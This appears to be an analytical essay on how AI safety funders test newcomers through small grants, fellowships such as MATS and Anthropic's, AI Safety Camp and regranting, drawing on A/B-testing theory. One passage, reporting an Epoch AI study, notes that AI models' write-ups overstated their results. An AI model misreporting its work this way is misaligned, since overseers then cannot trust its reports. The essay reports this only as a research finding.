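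Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, called the work on sparse autoencoders, including similar research at Anthropic, some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about how much the fund had contributed. This researcher thought Anthropic's study, published around the same time, was much more valuable because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible and said he lacked the expertise to settle it. If a fund manager could not judge how good one of the fund's most prominent results was, the fund's ratings of less prominent ones must be very uncertain.

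Sempere publicly described two of the grants, one of which gave Robert Miles $39,000 in 2019. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund made one such grant a year, it paid about 7 cents per view. Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected" but noted that nobody knew whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors.

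When the fund gave Miles $121,575 for another year, in 2023 or early 2024, he had not released a new video for about a year. Part of the money was for other work, such as advising researchers and building a large online guide to AI safety. The fund thought this work was less valuable than the videos, though the manager who investigated the grant still judged it well above the bar for funding. The first grant had shown that Miles could make popular videos, but that was only indirect evidence of how well he would do the other work.

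The smallest grant the fund described in the same report was one of the most informative for its price. Joshua Clymer, who had never done a technical AI safety project, received $1,500 for computing time to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He and his co-authors published a benchmark and found that, by default, the models do not. This was useful to know, and the fund could also see that Clymer had finished the project and reported a result that was discouraging for the approach.

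### Retraining grants without a published verdict

When the fund published its 2023 report, a reader asked what share of people with retraining grants were doing useful work several years later. The fund replied that it had no public data yet. Its own light checks suggested that the grants often helped people move into useful work quickly, and it hoped to share firmer data in a few months. It also planned to work with outside evaluators to reduce bias. It does not seem to have published the results before it closed three years later.

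This is a serious gap, because a retraining grant may produce no research at all. Its value depends almost entirely on what the person does next, which is fairly easy to count. Such grants are also not cheap. According to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's time, split between career changes and independent research. At that rate, six months of study costs $50,000, two and a half times as much as the test in the worked example.

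Coefficient Giving has published even less about its own career-transition grants. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists a total of $7,486,651 in grants for 2022 to 2025, but not the number of recipients or what they went on to do.

Mathieu Putz, writing on behalf of the programme, said that these grants are one-off by default and that he had the impression most people do not apply again. The funder can still learn which kinds of applicant do well, but it will rarely use what it learns about a particular person, so the field depends on employers and other funders to notice those who succeed.

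Coefficient Giving now also spends heavily on organisations that help people change careers. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that a single call for proposals drew 474 applications and led to $13,075,301 in awards to 28 organisations. That is nearly twice the four-year total for individuals, although the call was not limited to AI.

Some recipients of early-career grants doubt that the money achieved much. A former MATS fellow wrote that many in the same group got grants to continue their research after the programme, and that relatively little seems to have come of them. The fellow argued that funders had tried such grants many times without getting any field-changing research, and that they should raise the bar but not stop making them. Another researcher replied that funders had never really tried backing unconventional newcomers, and that a fair trial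 would give them at least two years, demand less output and have an experienced researcher follow how their thinking developed.

The former fellow had no statistics but knew many of the people involved, so the fellow's impression carries some weight when so little is public. If one grant in 50 produced a breakthrough, the chance of seeing none in 300 grants would be about 0.2%, but at a rate of one in 200 it would be 22%. So a lack of breakthroughs would rule out the more optimistic hopes for these grants, but they could still be worthwhile. People also disagree about whether any of the grants has led to a breakthrough, as the argument over sparse autoencoders shows.

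### What is lost when results stay private

Sempere shared the full notes on each grantee with some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. He decided not to publish the notes because grantees might find a public evaluation unfair or stressful, and most of those who failed had taken a reasonable risk. The ratings were also speculative, and a mistake could badly hurt the grantee.

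These are good reasons, but they mean outsiders can't check the review's most interesting claim, that experienced people did better. At least one 2019 grantee offered to have his evaluation published, but publishing only with consent would help less than it seems to, because people who expect a good rating are more likely to agree, so the published cases would look better than the rest.

The fund became more private as it grew. Bergal ended compulsory public reporting and believed that this brought in better applications. Detailed reports also became rarer because the managers were overwhelmed. She described this as giving up some of the fund's contribution to public knowledge to make more good grants. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million in total asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Many were presumably early in their careers and did not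 want a small grant to be the first thing an employer found. But Zhang came to think that some wanted privacy only because a public funding source can be a nuisance, and grew slightly more reluctant to make anonymous grants, though at least one other manager disagreed.

Poor record-keeping adds to the problem of secrecy about outcomes. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can, which advises donors, recommended the fund but said it should record more of its reasoning, and record it better. Without a written prediction, nobody, including the grantmaker, can later say whether a grant did better or worse than expected.

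The fund had promised to have outside researchers assess the results of three $30,000 grants from 2019. None of the three recipients appears by name in the fund's list for January 2022 to April 2023. They may have done poorly, found other work or decided not to apply again. Another funder that receives an application from one of them today can't tell from the list which of these happened, so it may have to pay to test that person again.

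A funder can publish lessons without exposing individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications that narrowly passed or failed, with the details fictionalised. This shows donors where the bar was, but not how the grants turned out. Simple totals would be enough to report outcomes. The fund made more than 25 retraining grants in 16 months, so it could have reported how many recipients were working in the field two years later without identifying anyone.

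Much of what the fund did learn was never written down. The Long-Term Future Fund said it was retiring its name because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Its former head will advise the Transformative AI Fund, and applications can go to other funders if the applicant agreed, but those funders won't have the managers' memories of who coped well when a project went wrong. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports, the first by the end of 2026, with totals that include private grants. If the reports also show how many first-time grantees return and how an independent reader rates their second projects, donors will be able to see whether the fund's tests work.

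## Fellowships as supervised trials

Someone who spends six months retraining on a grant may publish nothing, which leaves the funder with little to judge. In a fellowship, a mentor follows the work for weeks, can compare the fellow with others working on similar problems, and often has a say in whether the funding continues.

The mentor still sees only part of the work. Fellows at MATS can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Most also meet a research manager every week. Over 12 weeks, that comes to at least 12 hours of mentor meetings for 480 hours of research, so the mentor relies heavily on what the fellow chooses to report. The meetings can still show how the fellow reacts when an experiment fails.

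Supervision can also make a test less accurate. If the mentor picks the question and fixes the method, an ordinary researcher may finish a strong project. Success in the fellowship is then better evidence that the researcher can carry out a plan than that they can devise a good one.

### From application to job at MATS

Applications for the MATS programme that starts on January 19, 2027 closed on September 6, 2026. Applicants first choose broad research tracks. Those who do well then apply to individual "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Streams and applicants rank one another, and MATS sends each successful applicant a single offer in November.

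In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS, roughly 600 reached the last stage and about 120, or about 5% of applicants, received offers (MATS, 2026).

The stipend is $19,200 over the 12 weeks. The largest computing budget that MATS offers brings the total to $67,200, before housing, meals, travel and staff. The fellow submits a research plan midway through and presents the work at a symposium at the end.

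Fellows can then apply for the extension, which pays $7,680 a month. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and on a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and presentation, according to MATS (2026). About 75% of fellows continue. At Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, about 70% continue, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

With rates this high, an extension is only weak evidence that a fellow is strong. Suppose 30% of fellows are strong, and MATS extends 75% of all fellows, including every strong one. Then 40% of those who continue are strong. A refusal would be much stronger evidence, since in this example no one MATS refuses is strong. But outsiders can't easily tell a fellow who was refused from one who left for a job.

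Stricter selection comes later, when employers decide whom to hire. MATS also has a Residency for researchers with their own long-term agenda, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). It takes up to 30 residents a year. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so if each has 120 fellows, at most one fellow in twelve could become a resident.

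Nina Panickssery is one of the most successful examples of this path. She joined the summer 2023 cohort with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as her mentor. Her paper on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity won an award at a leading conference. MATS reports that she then joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several groups of fellows.

### Is a closer look worth three times the price?

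A fellowship costs much more than the $20,000 first grant in the worked example. The table shows that example recalculated for a $67,200 fellowship, with the same applicants, the same funding bar and a $200,000 follow-on grant.

| Test | Net value per person tested | Net value per $100,000 spent on tests | Follow-on grant needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 first grant | 0.74 | 3.7 | $26,000 |
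| $67,200 fellowship with the same error rates | 0.48 | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| $67,200 fellowship that makes no errors | 1.23 | 1.8 | $46,000 |

Even a fellowship that never misjudged anyone would create only half as much value per dollar as the cheap test. But it would create more value per person, so it makes sense when promising applicants are scarcer than money. The comparison leaves out training, which may be the larger benefit, and assumes that somebody competent reads the work from the cheap grants. Many fellows will also not use their whole computing budget.

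### What mentors see that applications do not show

Mentors at MATS rate each fellow on research skill in the field, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared these ratings with the fellows' applications in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. Data from the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The true shares are probably lower, because with so few people, nine measures would account for about 15% by chance.

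Applicants who scored high on a timed coding test were more likely to get in, but the scores were an especially poor predictor of mentors' ratings, with almost no correlation in three cohorts. MATS now recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. As with the NIH's review scores, the comparison covers only people who were admitted, so the test might still identify applicants who can't program at all.

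Either mentors learn a lot that applications don't show, or their ratings are very noisy. There is some evidence for noise. A single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments apparently also tends to rate the fellow's commitment more highly.

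Other reviewers score the fellows' research plans, and these scores barely correlate with the mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The plan scores also had almost no relation to whether fellows later published. The reviewers may have been measuring something else, such as how much a project would reduce risk, or a written plan may be a poor guide to a researcher's ability.

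None of this shows whether a fellow rated highly by one mentor will do well under another mentor, or alone. MATS could find out by asking a second researcher to judge each fellow's work a year after the programme, without knowing the first rating.

MATS records publications separately for fellows who finished in cohorts 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 and for those who finished in cohorts 6.1, 7.1 and 8.1, which seem to be the extensions. If so, figures in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* imply that 75% of extended fellows have published at least one paper since, compared with 61% of the others. But the extended fellows also had 6 to 12 more months of paid research time, which could explain the entire 14-point gap.

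### Whom the placement rates count

MATS says that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In a 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, including 29% who were working independently. Only 72 people responded, which MATS says was 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. The true share could therefore have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were.

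Neither figure has a comparison group, which is needed to estimate the programme's value. Suppose 65% of the people MATS admits would have found work in the field anyway. A placement rate of 75% then means that ten fellowships produce one additional worker, at a cost of $672,000 in stipends and computing. If only 25% would have, the cost per additional worker falls to about $134,000. MATS admits 5% of applicants, so the 65% figure is quite plausible.

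Applicants who nearly got in would make a good comparison group. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026. If few of them got a place later, comparing them with the 120 who received offers could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who end up in the field. With three cohorts a year, the estimate would soon become more precise.

In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni said that better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Fellowships therefore seem to both train people and give them a credential. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and MATS warns that they were probably more successful than average.

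Later funders want to know what a mentor learned about a fellow, and the mentor can tell them in a reference. A line on a CV shows only that the fellow was admitted, so it would help an ordinary fellow as much as a strong one.

### When the host is also the employer

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pairs each fellow with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and provides about $15,000 of computing a month. Pay and computing together come to about $125,000 per fellow, nearly twice the most MATS spends on them, though Anthropic's programme is also longer. Larkin cites an estimate that Anthropic admitted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants.

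More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 65% have published work from their fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. In an earlier posting, for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows had produced papers. The share may have fallen only because recent fellows have not finished writing.

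The hiring figure is better evidence than a placement rate that the fellowship produced useful information, because Anthropic hired these fellows after watching them work. But Anthropic selected both the fellows and the hires, and nobody outside the company can check whether it chose well. The figure also doesn't show how the fellows it hired compare with its other hires.

Unlike the employers in Terviö's model, Anthropic sees how a fellow works before its rivals do. This can hurt the field because another organisation might have more use for the same researcher but sees only the published paper. It may also wonder why Anthropic let a good fellow go, even if the right team just had no vacancy. Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows find full-time safety work elsewhere, which should reduce this problem.

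Other hosts have less to gain from keeping what they learn private. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship for people moving into full-time AI safety work or founding organisations. According to Larkin, it lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, so the stipend alone comes to $42,000. Founders should be judged by whether their organisation survives and does good work, which may take years to become clear.

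GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, publishes a list of its fellows' projects. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) introduces about three dozen people who each did a supervised project between January and April. Some extended earlier work, and others took up an entirely new subject, which is a better test of whether someone's ability carries over to a new project. The list lets other funders judge the work, but they would also need a record of where the fellows went next.

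### The cost of a new researcher at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to count the people who became researchers because of the camp, which none of the placement rates above measure.

Arb looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project and anything that followed from it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have entered AI safety anyway. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. With such a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

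A survey was less reliable because only 24 of 249 past participants replied. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which is 17% of those who replied but less than 2% of all past participants.

Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants would become new researchers. The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. By comparison, it calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's retraining grants cost $53,000 per person per year. It assumed that every such grant produced a new researcher, which favours the grants, but noted that the camp serves people at an earlier stage.

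These figures leave out a large cost, the time of participants and mentors, which the camp's budget of $600 to $3,000 per participant can't cover. If each participant gives up 100 hours that would otherwise have been worth $20 each, and the camp changes the career of one participant in thirteen, the participants' time alone adds $26,000 per new researcher.

Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that the organisers commissioned it and that Arb's directors once attended the camp. They also had to judge what each person would have done otherwise, and a less sympathetic assessor might have counted fewer than eight.

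The assessment counts new researchers without judging how good they are, which matters if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. The camp may have influenced Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, a respected AI safety group. If he produces ten times as much as a typical alumnus, most of the camp's value depends on whether he would have entered the field without it. Arb mentions that the camp could also help later funders by showing them which researchers are good, but it did not try to measure this. Projects that grew out of the camps did raise about $600,000 in outside grants.

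### Mentors decide what gets tried

A fellowship tests someone on a particular mentor's kind of research, and mentors look for different skills. In the summer 2026 applications to MATS, mentors of streams on interpretability, which tries to explain how AI models work inside, put the most weight on mathematics and research skills. Mentors of streams on control and oversight, which look for ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, preferred software engineers who work well with others. A mathematician who disappointed a control mentor could easily have impressed an interpretability mentor.

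At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. This raises the quality of first projects but gives newcomers no chance to test unusual ideas of their own. Such programmes are therefore a poor substitute for grants like the one that let John Wentworth test his own hypothesis.

Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, sorts the public project lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by research theme, such as mechanistic interpretability, and treats each project as a bet on where to train the next researchers. The resulting counts show which directions mentors offer places in, but not where newcomers would be most useful, because a promising direction with only two senior researchers will have few mentors, however much it needs people.

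Selection also increasingly favours people who already have a record. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook, and it accepts people without machine learning experience. But its scoring formula for the empirical track in summer 2026 gave half the weight to research skills, and multiplied that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from their chosen streams. An applicant who scored 80 out of 100 on every part before this adjustment would get 80 overall with directly relevant experience, but 64 with distant experience.

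Streams were also more likely to rank applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation than those with any other kind of referee, and MATS suggests pointing such references out to reviewers. In the most recent cohorts, a score for past publications was the best single predictor of later publications. A programme that wants to produce as many papers as possible should use that score, but it would then turn away the applicants it could learn the most about from a trial.

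### Do junior researchers still pay back the cost?

Newcomers have usually learned research by doing short, well-defined tasks, and AI agents are taking over many of these. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

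AI agents can also improve substantially during a fellowship. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly quadruple between MATS's application deadline in September and the end of the fellowship in April. A fellow could pass the trial because of a skill that is no longer needed when the follow-on grant begins.

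That leaves less time to benefit from investing in a newcomer. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and gets a 12-month extension will finish around April 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The table above gives a rough idea of how much further work a trial must lead to before it breaks even. If a year of research costs $100,000, as it did at the Long-Term Future Fund, the $20,000 first grant breaks even once the people who pass can expect about three more months of work. The fellowship needs about ten months with the same error rates, or five and a half with no errors. A short horizon therefore counts against expensive trials much more than cheap ones, and it would rule out both only if newcomers would stop being useful within months.

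Instead of funding a fellow, a funder could also give the full cost to an experienced researcher to spend on AI agents. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $144,000 over the 60 working days of a MATS fellowship. MATS allows its technical fellows a third of that.

The case for continuing rests on the tasks that agents still fail. If agents complete 46% of tasks, someone has to notice when they fail the rest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two unpublished research questions for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the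 engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

People who can spot such failures should become more valuable as agents produce more research. But the people who spotted them here were experienced, and it is much less clear that newcomers could, or how they will learn to if agents do the work that earlier researchers practised on. Programmes could train and test this skill by asking each fellow to find the errors in a set of AI-written papers. This would also let mentors compare fellows on the same task, which they can rarely do now.

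Better judgement makes scouting more valuable only if it raises the output of strong newcomers faster than that of the funder's alternatives. Suppose AI doubles what strong people produce in the worked example but doesn't change what ordinary people produce. If the funding bar also doubles, because established researchers gain from AI too, the net value of a $20,000 first grant falls slightly, from $37,000 to about $32,500 at the bar. If the bar stays the same, the average untested applicant clears it, and the funder no longer needs a test to justify the first grant.

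Fellowships may run short of supervision before they run short of money. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and many of the mentors work at the companies where agents are most capable. A mentor who spends an hour a week with a fellow could now spend it directing a team of agents instead. If the best mentors decide that this is a better use of their time, fellowships will lose the people whose judgement made them more valuable than funding alone.

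## How large, how many and chosen by whom

When a newcomer has no mentor, a funder learns about them mainly from the work the grant pays for. How much it learns depends on how large each grant is, how many people receive one and who chooses them.

### How large a test should be

A very small grant provides little useful information because its result rarely changes the funder's mind. If an untested applicant starts out below the bar for a larger grant, the funder needs fairly strong evidence before making one, and a week of work can seldom provide it. A very long grant is wasteful because the funder usually knows well before the end what it will decide.

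In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in companies' tests of new ideas. In their example, a chain with 1,000 business units expects an idea to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. By their formula, a test in 10 units is worth about 0.01% of revenue before costs, a test in 100 units is worth 0.26%, and a test in all 1,000 is worth 0.40%. Going from 10 units to 100 multiplies the value by almost twenty, while going from 100 to 1,000 increases it by only about half.

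The worked example follows the same pattern. Suppose a researcher costs $4,000 a month, so $20,000 pays for five months, and each month provides equally good, independent evidence. A test four times as long separates strong people from ordinary ones twice as clearly. The table assumes the funder chooses a sensible pass mark for each test length.

| First grant | Length | Strong people who pass | Ordinary people who pass | Value of information | Value added per extra $1,000 |
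|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 week | 14% | 7% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| $5,000 | 5 weeks | 45% | 15% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| $20,000 | 5 months | 70% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| $80,000 | 20 months | 95% | 3% | 1.44 | 0.01 |

Real projects probably have a sharper threshold, because an experiment that stops before its first result reveals much less than one that barely finishes. Later months may also add less information than the table suggests, since luck in choosing a topic affects the whole project. So whether a grant is enough to finish something matters more than its size. Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant was informative because he needed only computing time to complete his experiment.

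### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a funder has $5.4 million, spends $2,000 of staff time on each person it tests, and gives $200,000 to everyone who passes.

| First grant | People tested | Expected follow-on grants | Strong people among them | Units gained, compared with grants at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 125 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 31 |
| $20,000 | 100 | 16 | 7.0 | 70 |
| $80,000 | 50 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 48 |

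Cutting the first grant from $20,000 to $5,000 lets the funder test only 25 more people, because most of the money goes to follow-on grants. More ordinary people also pass the smaller test, so the funder makes more follow-on grants and finds fewer strong researchers. If the funder set no money aside for follow-on grants, it could test 771 people at $5,000 each, but would then need almost $28 million to fund the 139 who passed.

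The best size depends on what is scarce. If the funder has plenty of money but few promising applicants, the $80,000 test is better because it gains 0.96 units per person, compared with 0.70 for the $20,000 test. Very small grants make most sense when other funders reliably pay for the follow-on grants. The $5,000 test then does slightly better, gaining 191 units compared with 172.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

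Companies face a similar choice when they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how a company should divide a limited number of users among its untested ideas. The company should test many ideas on few users each if most of the gains come from rare, very large successes, and fewer ideas on more users each if they don't.

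The dividing line depends on α, the tail exponent of the Pareto distribution described earlier, which is lower when the tail is heavier. An early version of the paper, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, gives a simple argument for why the line is at α = 3:

1. The company adopts an idea only if its result is far better than chance would produce.
2. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so four times as many users let the company detect successes half as large.
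3. The total value of all successes larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α−1</sup>, so halving *x* multiplies the value by 2<sup>α−1</sup>.

If α is 2, putting four times as many users on one idea doubles the value, but spreading them over four ideas quadruples it. If α is 4, putting them all on one idea multiplies the value by eight, so one large test is better. If α is 3, both choices quadruple the value. This holds when tests are small and the average untested idea is not worth adopting, as with the applicants in the worked example.

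Azevedo and colleagues estimated the exponent at between 1 and 2, using about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A typical test had about 20 million users, and they concluded that Bing should run more tests, each with fewer users. They warned against applying the result to newer products or to something as different as anti-poverty programmes. They also had to watch for technical faults, which can produce a few extreme false results and make a thin tail look heavy.

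Smaller tests can be better even when the tail is thin. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) studied Netflix, where a bell curve described the effects of new ideas well. It found that if tests cost nothing to set up, Netflix should run several orders of magnitude more of them. Netflix's tests were far larger than the most efficient size, at which the value per user is highest. With a fixed cost per test, the best number of tests was lower but still at least several times what Netflix was running.

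In the worked example, nobody produces more than 10 units per $100,000, so there is no heavy tail, yet on a fixed budget the $20,000 test beats the $80,000 one. A grantmaker can therefore favour many small grants without believing in rare geniuses, provided each grant is large enough to be informative.

Sudijono and colleagues also found that companies demand too much proof before adopting an idea. Companies usually require a result so good that it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. In the simulations, this rule could lose nearly 80% of the possible gains. A follow-on grant costs far more than most changes to a website, which justifies some extra caution. But in the worked example, the funder should make the grant once it sees a 16% chance that the person is strong.

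### What changes when the subjects are people

The biggest difference between research and the tests that Azevedo and colleagues model is how luck is distributed. They assume that random error follows a bell curve, so an enormous result from a small test is almost certainly real. In research, an extraordinary first project may be a fluke, so a small test is a much less reliable way to find extraordinary people.

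The quality that carries over may also have a thinner tail than the results do. If its logarithm follows a bell curve, a common assumption about scientific careers, its tail eventually falls faster than any power of *x*. The tail is thin by this standard, however unequal researchers appear.

The gain from finding a good researcher is capped because a researcher can do only one person's work and needs a salary, whereas a good search feature can reach every user at little extra cost.

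People also respond to being tested, which web pages don't. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that most research on A/B tests leaves out the interests of the people who propose and run them. Sudijono and colleagues note that Netflix's experimenters have a reason to ask for more users than they need, because a larger test is easier to pass. A researcher has a similar reason to ask for a longer grant.

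### The cost of choosing and of waiting

The time spent reading applications can be worth almost as much as the grants. Asparouhova ran a personal programme called Helium Grants for two years, using mostly other people's money. By her account, which Critchlow quotes, she read about 4,000 applications and gave nearly $40,000 to 26 people. If each application took five minutes, she spent about 13 hours reading for every grant of about $1,500. She saved some effort by reviewing applications in batches at the end of each quarter.

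Advertising, payments and follow-up add to the overhead. The organiser of a small grant scheme described by The Chicken Coup recalled spending 30 to 40 hours on it, only about 10 of them reading applications. The organiser expected to spend another 40 to 80 hours helping grantees and writing up the lessons. Below some grant size, the overhead outweighs the benefit. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund recalled, without being sure of the exact figure, that the fund's administrators preferred not to make grants below about $2,000.

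Applicants whom nobody knows take the most time. One of the fund's managers estimated that interviewing them, collecting references and analysing their case takes at least 5 extra hours and often 10, and expected the average grant to do net harm without those checks. But SoGive, which gave £223,000 to six projects after detailed evaluations, planned a lighter process for its next round because the extra time had not added much.

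In the worked example, $2,000 of staff time adds 10% to the cost of a $20,000 grant but 40% to the cost of a $5,000 one. So a funder that makes tiny grants has to decide quickly, as BlueDot does, or it will spend much of its budget on choosing grantees.

Short grants also make researchers wait for decisions more often. If a decision takes two months and a researcher applies for more money only after finishing, the researcher is unpaid for two months out of every seven with five-month grants and two out of every fourteen with one-year grants. Applying in the third month of a five-month grant would avoid the unpaid months, but the funder would then have to decide before seeing the results.

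The funder can instead pay the researcher while it decides, as in the staged scheme described earlier, where $20,000 covers the month of the decision. Adding a month's pay of $4,000 to a $5,000 test would raise its cost by 80%. This is another reason to keep the smallest grants for students and people with jobs, who do not need the money to live on.

### Four ways of choosing

ACX Grants and Manifund are useful comparisons with Emergent Ventures and BlueDot. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants. Manifund, a charitable funding website, gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement, a practice called regranting.

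| Programme | Who decides | Scale | Follow-on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent Ventures | Tyler Cowen | 56 cohorts of winners since 2018 | None promised |
| ACX Grants | Alexander, with outside evaluators | 42 of 654 applicants in 2025, averaging about $42,000 | Winners can apply in later rounds |
| Manifund regranting | 22 individuals | 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, averaging about $15,000 | At each regrantor's discretion |
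| BlueDot rapid grants | BlueDot's staff | First 77 grants totalled just over $50,000, averaging about $650 | Separate career grants of up to $200,000 |

Cowen makes every decision at Emergent Ventures, though he sends many proposals to people who know the technical field. He does not advertise because he wants to avoid being swamped with applications. He hears about new projects almost every day, usually from past winners. The application form for the programme's AI branch is under two pages long, according to *Emergent Ventures AI*.

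A single judge can back people a committee might reject. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 49th cohort* (2025) includes a high school student in Kuala Lumpur who received "general career support", and *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort* (2025) includes an independent physicist in Lviv who is trying to derive matter and gravity from a single wave.

Cowen publishes little of what he learns about these people. The public lists give each winner a line or so and do not report results, and rejected applicants get no feedback. Other funders can still get names from the lists. Emergent Ventures funded "EN", a researcher developing treatments in Nigeria that use viruses to kill bacteria, before ACX Grants gave EN $60,000 in 2024. Alexander later wrote that Emergent Ventures deserved much of the credit.

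ACX Grants covers so many subjects that Alexander cannot judge them all. In the first round, he turned down some of the 656 applicants because he could not find anyone qualified to assess them (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results*). By the latest round, he had volunteer evaluators for each field, and about 100 more people had offered to help (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025).

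Alexander also publishes what became of the grants, so others can learn from them. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he reviewed two rounds that cost about $3 million. He was disappointed to find that people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy projects. Sempere had similarly found that, among the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, those with experience did better. Alexander also thought that people who worked fast and wrote clear applications were good bets. But many grantees did not reply to his request for updates. Clear writing is also weaker evidence now that applicants can use AI to produce it.

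Some ACX grants led to larger commitments. A first-round grant paid Nathan Ashby to explore lobbying in Australia on biosecurity and other catastrophic risks. After some policy successes, Ashby recommended a colleague, Greg Sadler, to continue the work. Astral Codex Ten announced $65,000 for Sadler in 2024, and he received another $65,000 in 2025. In this case, the programme had tested an idea as much as a person.

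BlueDot Impact made most of its first 77 rapid grants to participants and facilitators from its own courses, so it already knew something about them. It came to see the programme as a series of small bets on talented people, and sometimes invited people to apply. A grant of a few hundred dollars for computing time can show whether someone finishes an experiment, but not whether they could plan a year of research. BlueDot can act on what it learns by offering a career grant. It could test the value of the small grants by reporting how many recipients later got a career grant, and how those recipients did compared with people who got a career grant without a rapid grant first.

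### The Timaeus grants

Manifund's regrantors have individual budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. *money taste dealflow hustle trust*, an essay comparing grant programmes, treats good judgement and a supply of good applicants as separate assets. It favours regranting because regranting gives money to people with one or the other.

The best-known example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group. In 2023, four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues $143,200 to explore developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside an AI model during training. Evan Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting because donors could benefit from Hubinger's private knowledge.

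According to Richardson, the grant was also meant to test whether the approach was worth pursuing, more than to produce major results. He thinks it was worth pursuing, and cites numerous papers by the group and its collaborators. Timaeus later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety. Hoogland said the regrants let the team start months earlier and, because they were public, helped convince other funders.

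Richardson works for Manifund and describes his views as low-confidence. He thinks Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway. It is unclear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund was persuaded by the research or by the names of the people who had backed it. Much of the scouting had happened before the grant, at MATS, where Hubinger had seen Hoogland work.

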